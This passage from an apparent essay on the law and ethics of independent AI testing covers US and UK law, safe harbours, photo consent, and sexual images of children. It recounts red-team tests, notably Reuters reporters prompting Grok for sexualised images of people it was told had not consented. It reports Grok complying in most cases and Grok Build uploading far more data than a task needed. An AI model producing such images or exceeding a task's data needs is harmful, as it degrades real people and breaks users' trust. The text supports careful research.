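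Southen's prompts did not circumvent anything, but returning after a ban did. Midjourney gave no reason for the bans. The timing suggests that it objected to his publishing the results rather than to his prompts, but outsiders can't be sure. Either way, the bans harmed the public, because someone without an account can't check whether the company has fixed the problem.

### What US law adds

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and lets victims sue. For decades it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorised access.

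Christian Sandvig, lead author of *Auditing Algorithms*, went to court with other researchers to find out whether breaking a website's terms is a crime under the Act. Two of them planned to create fictitious accounts on hiring websites to test for discrimination, which the sites' terms forbade. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Act. He reasoned that otherwise every website owner could write criminal law. His reasoning fits test personas very well, but other courts need not follow it because he was a trial judge.

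The Supreme Court interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and other US courts have to follow its reading. A police sergeant in Georgia had accepted money to look up a number plate in a database that he was allowed to use for his work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his access, because the Act depends on whether people may enter a particular part of a computer, not why they do it. The Court compared this to a gate that is either up or down. On this view, users with a valid chatbot account have already passed the gate, and asking a forbidden question doesn't take them anywhere new. But users who trick the product into showing them a stranger's stored conversations have gone through a gate that was down.

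In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract can make access unauthorized or only a technical barrier can. Testers are therefore at most legal risk after a company has directly told them to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that Power Ventures had broken the Act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook formally demanded that it stop. The situation of a researcher who opens a new account after a ban is more like Power Ventures' than the sergeant's.

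In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. It also said that breaking terms of service, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites, is not enough for a charge. But its definition of security research covers only testing done "solely" to investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability". An AI agent that leaks passwords when it reads hidden text clearly has such a flaw, while a chatbot's tendency to give bad medical advice may not count as one.

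HackerOne runs programmes through which companies receive reports of security flaws. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the 2022 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but had not received any when it announced its own alternative in January 2026, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The 2022 policy also binds only federal prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it.

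Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. One already covers security research, and a petition asked for another to let researchers investigate bias and similar problems in generative AI. In October 2024 the Librarian refused, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office accepted that the research was important, but found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their platforms, including the power to close accounts, and that an exemption from Section 1201 would not change this.

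This reason is partly reassuring because it suggests that copyright law is not the main obstacle to such research. But researchers whose tests require breaking an access control still lack a clear exemption unless their work counts as security research. The next round of decisions is due in 2027.

A company can also sue for breach of contract, even over conduct that breaks no hacking or copyright law. hiQ Labs, a firm that collected public LinkedIn profiles, persuaded an appeals court in 2022 that this probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year a trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the firm accepted a $500,000 judgment. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, partly for breach of contract, after the group collected posts to study hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, saying that X was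 trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed.

Defending a lawsuit is expensive even for researchers who win, and a company's terms can add to the cost. Anthropic requires users to cover its losses and reasonable legal fees if they breach its terms or someone alleges that they did. OpenAI requires organisations, but not individuals, to cover third-party claims against it over their use of its products. A small campaign group should read that clause before an employee opens an account on its behalf.

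### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to remove these risks voluntarily. In early 2024 they reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Some already promised not to sue certain researchers, but these promises mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so either company could deny protection to a researcher whose work it disliked.

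The paper proposed two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to close their accounts for doing the research, and to reinstate any it closes by mistake. Researchers need both, because a company that made only the legal promise could still close their accounts, as Midjourney did with Southen.

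The risk that abusers will pretend to be researchers is a weak objection to a legal safe harbour, because a court can look at what the person did and withhold protection from an abuser. It is a stronger objection to a technical safe harbour, because a company has to decide quickly whether to stop a suspicious account. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities and non-profit organisations could vouch for researchers in advance, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals afterwards. Vouching would do little to help an unaffiliated artist like Southen, and Longpre and colleagues concede that companies might choose only a few partners or leave out their critics.

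The evidence that fear deters research is weaker than the argument for it. It comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, all of whom had gone ahead with such research, so, as they acknowledge, it leaves out anyone the risks had put off altogether. The conversations show that researchers worry about losing access, but they can't be used to estimate how many studies were never done.

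OpenAI widened its legal promise to include "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

Appeals processes have become more common. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found evidence of one at only three of the seven companies. The three did not include Google or Anthropic, but both now let users appeal, as does SpaceXSI. However, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI invite appeals from users who think the company has made an error, which is of little use to a researcher who knowingly broke a rule and thinks it should not apply to research.

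### HackerOne's safe harbour, clause by clause

In January 2026 HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any company using its services can adopt. The full text is in HackerOne's one-page *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*.

A company that adopts it declares good-faith AI research to be "authorized activity". The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access, so this declaration should weaken a criminal case as well as a civil one. The company also exempts the research from any terms or usage policies that would interfere with it, though only "on a limited basis". It promises not to sue the researcher or report them to anyone, even for bypassing technical protections. That promise covers a claim by the company under Section 1201. If somebody else sues, the company will take steps, on request, to make it known that the researcher acted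 in good faith.

The definition of good-faith research is broader than the Justice Department's. It covers tests for a potential flaw, a vulnerability or an "unintended outcome", so it can include testing a chatbot for bad medical advice. It also omits the Justice Department's word "solely", which helps journalists, who want to publish a story as well as expose a danger. Researchers must design their work to avoid harming anyone and use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of the system or of "those who use" it.

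That last phrase leaves some people out. A newspaper that collects copied passages as evidence for a copyright suit is not primarily promoting safety. Researchers who study what an image generator does to photographs of strangers are protecting people who may never have used the generator, and a hostile lawyer could argue that this work falls outside the definition. Although a sensible company would not make that argument, a safe harbour is meant for dealings with companies that might.

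The promise covers research that people report to the company while its programme is running, so a tester who publishes without ever telling the company can't rely on it. The statement also lists examples of possible bad faith, including withholding findings until the company pays and taking sensitive data. The list includes reverse engineering only when the aim is to build a competing product, a much narrower restriction than the bans in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms.

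A company can promise not to sue only over systems it owns or controls. Suppose an online shop adopts the safe harbour for a customer-service chatbot that runs on OpenAI's model. The shop has given up its own right to sue, but OpenAI has not. The same problem arises when an AI agent connects to someone else's email service. No company can waive the criminal law, which matters most for tests involving sexual images of children.

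HackerOne's safe harbour text does not directly cover account closures. A company that exempts a researcher from its terms can hardly close the account for breaking them, but many companies reserve the right to close accounts for other reasons. The text therefore provides a legal safe harbour but, at most, part of a technical one, which would protect researchers from losing their accounts.

The statement that companies adopt also does not name anyone to decide disputes about good faith. HackerOne says in its *Safe Harbor* guidance that an organisation should not decide this alone and cannot withdraw protection retroactively. These are good principles, but they are not in the statement itself. HackerOne also explains that adopting the statement does not change which of a company's systems are open to testing, so researchers also need to check the company's list of those systems.

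No major AI developer appears to have announced adopting the safe harbour. In its launch announcement, HackerOne (2026) listed Anthropic as a customer but did not say that Anthropic or anyone else had signed up. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. Companies that adopt the safe harbour display a badge on their HackerOne page, so researchers can quickly check whether it applies.

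### Whether breaking a contract makes research unethical

Most independent testers therefore work without a promise of protection, and many of them break a contract. Some people would say that breaking the contract is enough to make the research unethical, because the tester agreed to the terms, received the service in return, and then did what they had agreed not to do. *The Menlo Report* lists respect for law among its four principles, and a contract is a legal obligation.

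The usual reply is that clicking "accept" is a weak promise, because companies write the terms, rarely negotiate them and change them when they like, and most users never read them. This is a good defence for ordinary users but a weaker one for researchers, who are supposed to read the terms before they start. Someone who accepts a rule while planning to break it is more like a person making a false promise than a user who never noticed the rule.

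Researchers can answer that they had no honest alternative. If every maker of a leading chatbot forbids outside safety tests, nobody can test these products independently without breaking a contract or asking the company for permission. The company can refuse, and is most likely to do so when it expects unfavorable results. Contracts normally bind people because both sides were free to refuse them, but these products affect even people who have never used them, so the public can't avoid the effects by refusing the terms.

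The history of discrimination testing supports this reply. Testers lied to landlords by posing as prospective tenants, and in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982) the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue over false information about vacancies, although she had never intended to rent. American law evidently does not treat a tester's deception as disqualifying. But those testers were helping to enforce a federal law, the Fair Housing Act. Most people who test chatbots are enforcing only their own view of what a safe product should do, which may be mistaken.

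Critics of rule-breaking also worry that others will use the same excuse. A firm that copies millions of answers to train a cheap rival can call its work research too. If companies can't tell such firms from real researchers, they may set stricter limits that hurt careful researchers first. Openness is the best protection against this. Wang and colleagues published their names, methods and query limits, which someone stealing a product's output would not do.

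The argument from contract also wrongly treats all terms alike, when their moral weight, like that of safeguards, depends on whom they protect. A ban on collecting other people's private information protects those people, and a researcher who collects it would wrong them even without a contract. Limits on heavy use protect everyone who shares the service. A ban on causing reputational harm protects only the company, so it has little moral weight. Bans on automated access prevent overload and copying, but they also make large studies of the websites almost impossible.

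A breach of contract is therefore a reason against a study, but good evidence on an important question can outweigh it. Researchers should not break the terms if they could get the same answer through the API or by typing a few hundred questions by hand, or if their question is trivial, as it was in the Columbia professor's letters to restaurants. Wang and colleagues have a much stronger case, because they put little load on the services, used no private data, and answered a question that could not be answered through the API, about products with hundreds of millions of users.

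Researchers who decide to break one of a company's terms should say in their report which one and why, so that readers can judge the decision. They should also consider who will bear the consequences. A professor may be willing to lose an account or face a lawyer's letter, but the account is often in the name of a student, who has more to lose and had less say in the plan.

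## Photographs of people who are not taking part

A company can agree not to enforce its terms against a tester, but it can't consent on behalf of the people whose pictures the tester uploads. The risk to them is greatest in tests of image generators, which can turn an ordinary photograph into a degrading one. Chatbots that describe pictures and services that recognise faces raise some of the same problems.

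### What happens to an uploaded picture

A researcher who uploads a photograph gives the company a copy and loses control of it. xAI, the company behind Grok, promises to delete conversations within 30 days of a user's request, unless it needs them "for legal, compliance, or safety purposes", according to its May 2026 privacy policy as recorded by ConductAtlas. For safety reasons, a company might well keep a record of a test that provokes harmful images. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* notes that xAI may also pass personal information to contractors and related companies. A researcher therefore can't promise a volunteer that the photograph will be deleted within 30 days.

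Many chatbot companies also train new models on what users enter unless the user opts out, and some offer no opt-out. Opting out of training doesn't stop a company from storing the picture, and storage rules can change. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that Anthropic began keeping user data for 30 days when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although it had agreed with several business customers not to keep any.

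The picture may also reach a company that the researcher has never dealt with. For *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates technology companies, tested "nudify" apps, which make clothed people look naked. One app warned that xAI might process uploaded images.

The product also stores whatever it makes from the picture, and strangers can sometimes see it. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026 *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website.

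### Four kinds of consent

A person can agree to any of these without agreeing to the rest:

- **Being photographed:** someone may take the picture and keep it.
- **Posting:** someone may show the picture to other people, for example on a public profile.
- **Upload:** a particular researcher may put the picture into a particular product, which may then store it.
- **Output:** the product may make something new from the picture, and the researcher may keep or show the result.

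*Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (Reuters, 2026) describes a 31-year-old woman who posted a clothed photograph of herself on X, where strangers asked Grok to strip her down to a bikini. She told Reuters she had assumed Grok would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating. She had chosen to post the photograph, but she had not agreed to anyone giving it to Grok or to the pictures Grok made from it. A researcher who used the same photograph to test whether Grok had improved would need her permission for both.

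When a product only describes a picture, it is fair to argue that one more upload does little harm, because people who post pictures in public know that others may copy them. If a researcher wants a chatbot to count the chairs in a conference hall, the strangers in the background have little to fear, and blurring their faces first does not affect the test. The argument fails when the product makes a new picture of someone, because the test then creates a harmful image that did not exist before.

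Nobody can give fully informed consent to what an AI product will generate from their photograph, because nobody knows the result in advance. A reporter for *The Verge* asked Grok to remove clothing from photographs of himself. Grok also generated genitals, which he had not requested, and a naked companion for him, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026). A researcher who recruits volunteers instead of using their own photographs should describe the worst plausible result before asking for consent, and ask again once the volunteer has seen the actual result.

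### The Reuters test of Grok

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok's public account to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (The New York Times, 2026) estimates that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. X announced restrictions on 14 January 2026 (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026). Nine Reuters reporters began testing Grok the same day, and the agency published the results in *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026).

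*Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, carried by The Independent, reports that the six men and three women, based in the US and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to show the subject in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it that the subject was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented. Sometimes they added that the person was shy or had survived abuse. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which could have broken American law.

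One reporter asked Grok to put a friend's sister in a purple bikini and admitted not having her permission. Grok produced the picture. Another uploaded a photograph of a male colleague and said the colleague was self-conscious, the picture was for an office joke and, later, that he had been abused as a child. Grok produced a picture of the man in a small grey bikini, covered in oil. It kept making sexualised images after the reporter said the man had seen the pictures and was crying.

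Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 cases (82%) in the first round. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had warned it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In a second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied in 29 of 43 cases (67%). Reuters could not tell whether the product had changed. Grok described a request as inappropriate in only seven cases. At other times it did not respond, gave a generic error message or returned pictures of different people, apparently AI-generated.

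The reporters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined, so refusing such requests was feasible.

#### Real consent and its stated absence

The test works because a chatbot can't observe consent and has only the user's word for it. The reporters could therefore use pictures of participants and still find out what Grok does when a user admits that the subject has not agreed. Unlike the pretexts in *Fake Friend*, which made a request look innocent, the reporters' false stories made it look worse, so they could hardly have tricked Grok into complying.

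Photographs of real people were also useful because X had promised to stop Grok undressing real people, and the company could easily have dismissed a test that used invented ones.

Avoiding nudity probably limited the test less than one might expect. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined requests that led Grok to sexualise people on X. About 60% asked for more revealing clothing or a more revealing pose, 54% asked for a sexualised outfit, and 42% asked it to remove clothing or increase nudity (a request could fall into several groups). But few real abusers are likely to say that their victim is crying, so the 82% is the rate at which Grok complied with blatantly cruel requests, not a typical rate.

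The figures also can't show whether the warnings made any difference, because Reuters reported how many of the successful requests contained them but not how many of the refused requests did. Sending each request twice, once with the subject's stated consent and once without, would have shown whether consent affected Grok's responses.

The sex of the subjects may also matter. *The Verge*'s reporter found that Grok readily undressed men in pictures at a time when it may have stopped undressing women. Six of Reuters' nine reporters were men, and the published totals don't separate the sexes. If Grok was stricter with pictures of women, the totals overstate how often it would have sexualised them.

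#### Pressure among colleagues

The Independent's account doesn't explain how the nine reporters agreed to take part, or whether they could withdraw after seeing a result. Colleagues may find it hard to refuse, especially if an editor proposes the test, and they then have to work with people who have seen the pictures. The two rounds produced sexualised images in 74 cases, or about eight per reporter. Because this was journalism, no ethics board had to review the test.

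A few changes would have reduced the pressure. Someone with no authority over the reporters could have asked for volunteers in private and let anyone drop out without giving a reason. Each reporter could also have uploaded only photographs of themselves. The invented story could still have called the person a friend or colleague, and Grok probably couldn't have detected that it was the reporter.

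### Substitutes for strangers' photographs

Researchers who need pictures of people have four main alternatives to taking them from strangers.

| Source | Who could still be harmed | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting volunteers | The volunteer, if the output is worse than expected or leaks | Realistic, but usually few people, and not a typical group |
| Licensed photographs | The model, who may have agreed to advertising but not to this | Varied and easy to obtain, but often more polished than personal snapshots |
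| Generated faces | Nobody directly, unless the face resembles a real person | Large, balanced sets are possible, but a product may treat invented people differently |
| Public figures | The public figure | Good for testing whether a product recognises someone, but a poor guide to how it treats private people |

Volunteers give the most realistic test, but some tests are too dangerous even for them. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026) tested methods of altering photographs invisibly so that AI tools can't undress the people in them. To find out whether a method works, a researcher has to try to produce the nude image. *BODYBENCH* ruled out real photographs because the procedure could harm the person shown "even with informed consent", since the image could still leak.

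They generated 648 pictures of clothed adults instead, three for each combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four backgrounds. Recruiting such a balanced group of volunteers would be slow and expensive. They could also measure whether an edited face still looked like the original, because this comparison doesn't require a real person.

The Tech Transparency Project used generated pictures of women to test apps in the Apple and Google stores. It found that 18 of 46 Apple apps and 20 of 49 Google apps could undress women or show them scantily clad. These results are good evidence of danger to real women, because the apps are built to edit any picture a user uploads. A refusal is harder to interpret, because a product may react to signs that a picture is artificial. Grok's own app blocked the group's attempts to remove women's clothes, but this doesn't contradict Reuters, whose reporters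 made milder requests at a different time. Researchers can check whether artificial faces affect the results by repeating a few of the milder requests with photographs of themselves.

A photograph's licence often gives only the photographer's permission, and the person pictured may not have consented. IBM built a face dataset from Flickr pictures whose licences permitted reuse, but neither the uploaders nor the people pictured had agreed to that use. If a use could embarrass the person pictured, the researcher should ask that person directly. Some licensed photographs may also be in the product's training data, which could affect how the product handles them.

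Public figures are the most tempting substitute because their pictures are easy to find. They also used to be the usual targets of sexual AI images. But in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, a study of such images on the forum 4chan, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) found that 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. A product that blocks edits of famous faces may not block edits of a classmate's photograph, so a test on film stars could make it look safer than it is.

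Sexualised images harm public figures too. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that the British MP Jess Asato has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok over sexualised images of her. Researchers can reasonably ask a chatbot to name a politician in an official portrait, but they shouldn't ask it to edit the portrait to show her in a bikini.

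### *Saving Face* and the people in the test set

A test can harm the people whose faces it uses even if it creates no new pictures. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) built CelebSET, a set of photographs of 80 celebrities, to audit commercial face-analysis services, and then examined the ethics of what they had done in *Saving Face*. The celebrities were divided equally between darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, with ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures of each person.

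In October 2019 they ran the pictures through services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. Clarifai's service was 19 percentage points more accurate at identifying the gender of lighter-skinned men than of darker-skinned women. Microsoft and Amazon, whose gender classification earlier audits had criticised, had gaps of at most half a point on that task, but both had gaps of about 29 points in estimating age. Audits apparently push companies to fix the task being tested but not others.

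Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the celebrities pictured had not agreed to be in a face-recognition test, and describe them as effectively unreachable. An offer to remove anyone who objected would do little, since many would never learn they were included. Removing people would also change the test, making later results harder to compare with earlier ones.

An audit meant to protect a group can also put its members' privacy at greater risk than anyone else's. The collection used to build CelebSET had far fewer pictures of Black celebrities than of white ones, so a balanced test had to use a larger share of the Black celebrities' pictures. Raji and colleagues say that a picture from the Black group was twice as likely to be included. The difference may have been much larger, because their count of the collection shows about 11 white faces for every Black one.

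A successful audit can also harm the people in the photographs. If it leads a company to make its face-recognition service more accurate, police forces and immigration authorities may use that service against the people the audit was meant to help. Gender classification can harm transgender people even when it becomes more accurate overall. Raji and colleagues conclude that auditors should first ask whether a product ought to do the task at all.

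These concerns don't make such audits wrong, since nobody would have found the 19-point gap without pictures of darker-skinned women. But auditors now have better options, such as paying volunteers from under-represented groups or using generated faces for tasks that don't depend on a real identity.

Publishing a test set is harder to justify than using it. Raji and colleagues released CelebSET in full, which lets others check the audit but also lets companies train on the pictures and do well on the test without improving elsewhere. Others could also reuse the faces for purposes the auditors would never have chosen. Although the paper describes the set as lacking children, the youngest subject was 14, so feeding the whole set into an image editor could cause serious harm. Qiwei and colleagues could publish their set of 648 invented adults with much less risk.

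### Rules for handling the pictures

Researchers can prevent much of the harm by deciding how to handle the pictures before uploading any. The rules below apply to any picture of a real person, including volunteers' photographs.

**Before the upload**

- Record which of the four kinds of consent each person has given, and for which product. Someone who agreed to a test of one chatbot has not agreed to a test of an unknown app.
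- Turn off training where the product allows it, and note the setting and the date. This limits later use of the picture and lets readers see what the subject was exposed to.
- Use a private chat, not a public account. Grok is built into X, where generated images can spread publicly, as Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) points out, so the test itself could publish the picture.
- Crop or cover bystanders, and remove hidden data such as the location. The company can't leak what it never received.
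- Keep other people's files off any device on which an AI agent runs. In one test xAI's coding tool, Grok Build, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, Axios reported.

**Storing and deleting**

- Keep the outputs encrypted, away from the subjects' names, and open to as few people as possible. Turn off automatic backups, which can copy a degrading picture to a family tablet.
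- Delete the conversation from the product once the result is safely recorded, but tell volunteers that the company may keep a copy.
- Set a date for deleting the researcher's own copies. Deleting them at once protects the subject best, but the researcher may need them if the company disputes the result. Two state attorneys general sued Elon Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images in November 2026, ten months after Reuters began its test, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). A sensible compromise is to keep the prompts and a written description indefinitely, and to leave any disputed images with a lawyer, provided that the subject agrees and the images are legal to hold.

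**Blurring and publishing**

- Publish counts and descriptions unless readers need to see the picture. The story of the man in the grey bikini makes Reuters' point without showing him.
- If a picture is necessary, cover everything that could identify the person, including tattoos, distinctive clothes and the room. Friends can recognise someone whose face is hidden. Use a solid block, because software can sometimes partly undo a light blur.
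- Cover intimate areas even when the person is invented, as Qiwei and colleagues did, so that the report doesn't circulate sexual images itself. Label the person as AI-generated, or readers may go looking for her.
- Show volunteers the exact picture and caption before publication, and let them refuse. After publication, withdrawing consent can't recall the copies that other people have saved.

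## Sexual images and images of children

The rules for storing and blurring pictures apply only to pictures that a researcher may lawfully hold. They do not cover sexual images of children, which lawyers and child-protection groups call child sexual abuse material (CSAM). If an image generator produces such an image during a test, the researcher may already have committed a crime, because making or possessing the image is itself the offence, and a research purpose is usually no defence.

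### Why making the image is the offence

Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt argue in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that this material does harm as soon as someone creates it, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when someone shares it. This claim is easy to accept when the image shows a real child, but harder when the child is invented and only the tester sees the image.

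A tester can't be sure that a child in a generated image is invented. Some open models were trained on photographs of real abuse, and offenders also build models to depict particular victims. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes a web page that linked to models featuring 128 named victims of abuse.

A test of refusals is informative only if the product might comply, and in this case complying would be a crime. Researchers who send 20 requests expecting 20 refusals therefore have no lawful way to find out that they were wrong.

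Researchers have more freedom with sexual images of adults than with those of children, because adults can consent to such images and nobody can consent to them on a child's behalf. Images of invented adults require no consent. Under English law, however, someone can commit an offence by requesting a fake intimate image of an adult who has not consented, even if the product refuses. The Reuters reporters had their subjects' consent but still avoided requesting full nudity.

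### The risk to testers in the United States

American law is less absolute than people often assume. The First Amendment protects purely virtual images that are not based on any real child, unless they are obscene, as Lawfare explains. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, notes that this protection does not extend to faked pornographic images of real teenage girls. And a federal obscenity statute, Section 1466A, can apply even if no real child exists, according to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*

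These distinctions are little help to a tester, who can't know before generating an image whether it will resemble a real child or whether a jury would find it obscene.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, is the best-known advocate for changing the law on illegal images. In *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, a January 2026 television interview by Landers, Cuevas and Craig, she said that the law has no exception or defence for research or testing. Malicious users try everything, she said, while the people trying to stop them work "with one hand tied behind their backs".

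Some evidence suggests that the risk deters testing. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* found that legal risk was hindering such tests at mainstream AI companies. Companies have an interest in blaming the law for tests they didn't run, but *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) includes a similar account from an engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology. He said Thorn would do more of this work itself if it knew which parts were legally risky.

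Mithani's article mentions no prosecution of a good-faith tester, so the chance of one may be small. But the penalties are so severe that few researchers would want to depend on a prosecutor's goodwill.

### American proposals for a safe harbour

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, tightly limited law that would let AI companies test their models for this material without fear of prosecution. Mithani also sets out three weaker options:

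- **A Justice Department letter:** the department could promise not to prosecute, but the promise would be as easy to withdraw as its 2022 policy on security research.
- **An executive order:** the next president, or the same one, could revoke it.
- **Private agreements:** each company could negotiate its own terms with the department, which would be slow and would favour companies with good lawyers.

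To stop abusers from posing as testers, Pfefferkorn suggests giving immunity only to people a company employs or contracts. That would exclude most impostors, but also every academic, journalist and campaign group that tests a product without the company's permission.

In its child-protection blueprint, *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), OpenAI asks the states for a safe harbour covering good-faith efforts to detect and report abuse, "conduct safety research and red-teaming", and develop protective technology. It also asks for clear federal protection for tests that involve images. It says a safe harbour should not shield negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct.

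The blueprint describes those who need protection as "providers", meaning companies such as OpenAI, so outside researchers might not qualify. They could end up worse off, because the blueprint also asks states to make clear that trying to produce this material is a crime even when a safeguard blocks the attempt. It says this would support action "when offenders repeatedly test safeguards", but a careful study of refusals also tests safeguards repeatedly. Researchers could argue that they never intended to obtain an image, but they would be doing so as defendants in a criminal case.

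Under both proposals as written, an OpenAI employee could probably lawfully send a prompt that a professor could not. There is good reason to punish attempts, because someone who keeps trying to make abuse images is dangerous even if they fail. States that follow OpenAI's advice on attempts should therefore say explicitly how the rule applies to outside research.

Congress does not appear to have acted on a safe harbour. In March 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* listed a House bill that would ban child pornography made with AI, but the House had not passed it. A Senate bill covered by the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* concerns training data, not tests of finished products. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Washington would rather punish big technology companies and see a safe harbour as a favour to them. Their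 objection is a fair reason to attach conditions, but not to leave a dangerous product untested.

By August 2025, 45 states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited child abuse images, according to a count by the campaign group Enough Abuse that OpenAI cites. Few states are known to make an exception for adversarial testing. Arkansas has one in its law on possession, but researchers there still can't rely on it because it doesn't protect them from federal law.

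### The UK's testing defence

English law accepts a "legitimate reason" as a defence to possessing an indecent image of a child, but not to making one, and a tester whose prompt produces such an image has probably made it. The exceptions for making these images are so narrow that Parliament used the *Online Safety Act 2023* to add one for Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator.

In November 2025 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that testers could be prosecuted if they created illegal images, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government's bill already contained a power to authorise tests for child abuse images. Hanson explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the government wanted to widen this power to cover extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images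 of adults, and text such as advice on grooming children.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give a defence to people whom the Secretary of State has authorised to test technology. The section does not protect anyone by itself. Several other sections in Part 5 also matter to testers.

| Section | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
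| 111 | Allows regulations that create a defence for authorised testers | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| 112 | Lists the offences that the defence can cover, including making indecent images of children and requesting fake intimate images of adults | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| 99 | Makes it a crime to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, unless the maker took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use | In force since 29 June 2026 |
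| 72 | Makes it a crime in England and Wales to possess, make or supply a tool built or adapted to create child abuse images, with up to five years in prison | Not in force by late August 2026 |

The government does not appear to have made any regulations under Section 111 yet. If it has not, nobody can use the defence, and a tester who makes an illegal image today is in the same legal position as before the Act.

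According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but the minister can then choose testers without returning to Parliament. The minister can attach conditions, charge fees to recover costs, and suspend or withdraw permission. The regulations may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government left these details out of the Act because AI changes quickly and the conditions are likely to be technical.

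Independent researchers could qualify in principle, because Section 111 refers to "persons" and does not require them to work for a company or charity. Their chances look poor in practice, because the government's factsheet refers to "relevant organisations" and the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes the testers as technology firms and child-safety charities. MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) gives the example of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images. A university laboratory with secure computers might persuade a minister, but a freelance journalist almost certainly would not.

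Researchers who share their own models also need to consider the law outside Britain and America. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* argues that, under German law, a researcher can be the responsible provider of a model and face charges over child sexual abuse material that users generate with it. Forbidding this use in the model's terms may even count against the researcher, because it shows that they foresaw it. Hosting the model outside Germany does not guarantee protection from prosecution.

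### Whether to limit testing to authorised bodies

The case for limiting testing to a short list of testers is stronger here than anywhere else in AI research. In other areas, a court can decide afterwards whether someone was a genuine researcher, but by then an impostor would already have created abuse images. An authorised body can also keep the images on isolated computers, vet its staff and admit inspectors, and having fewer testers means fewer sets of files that could leak.

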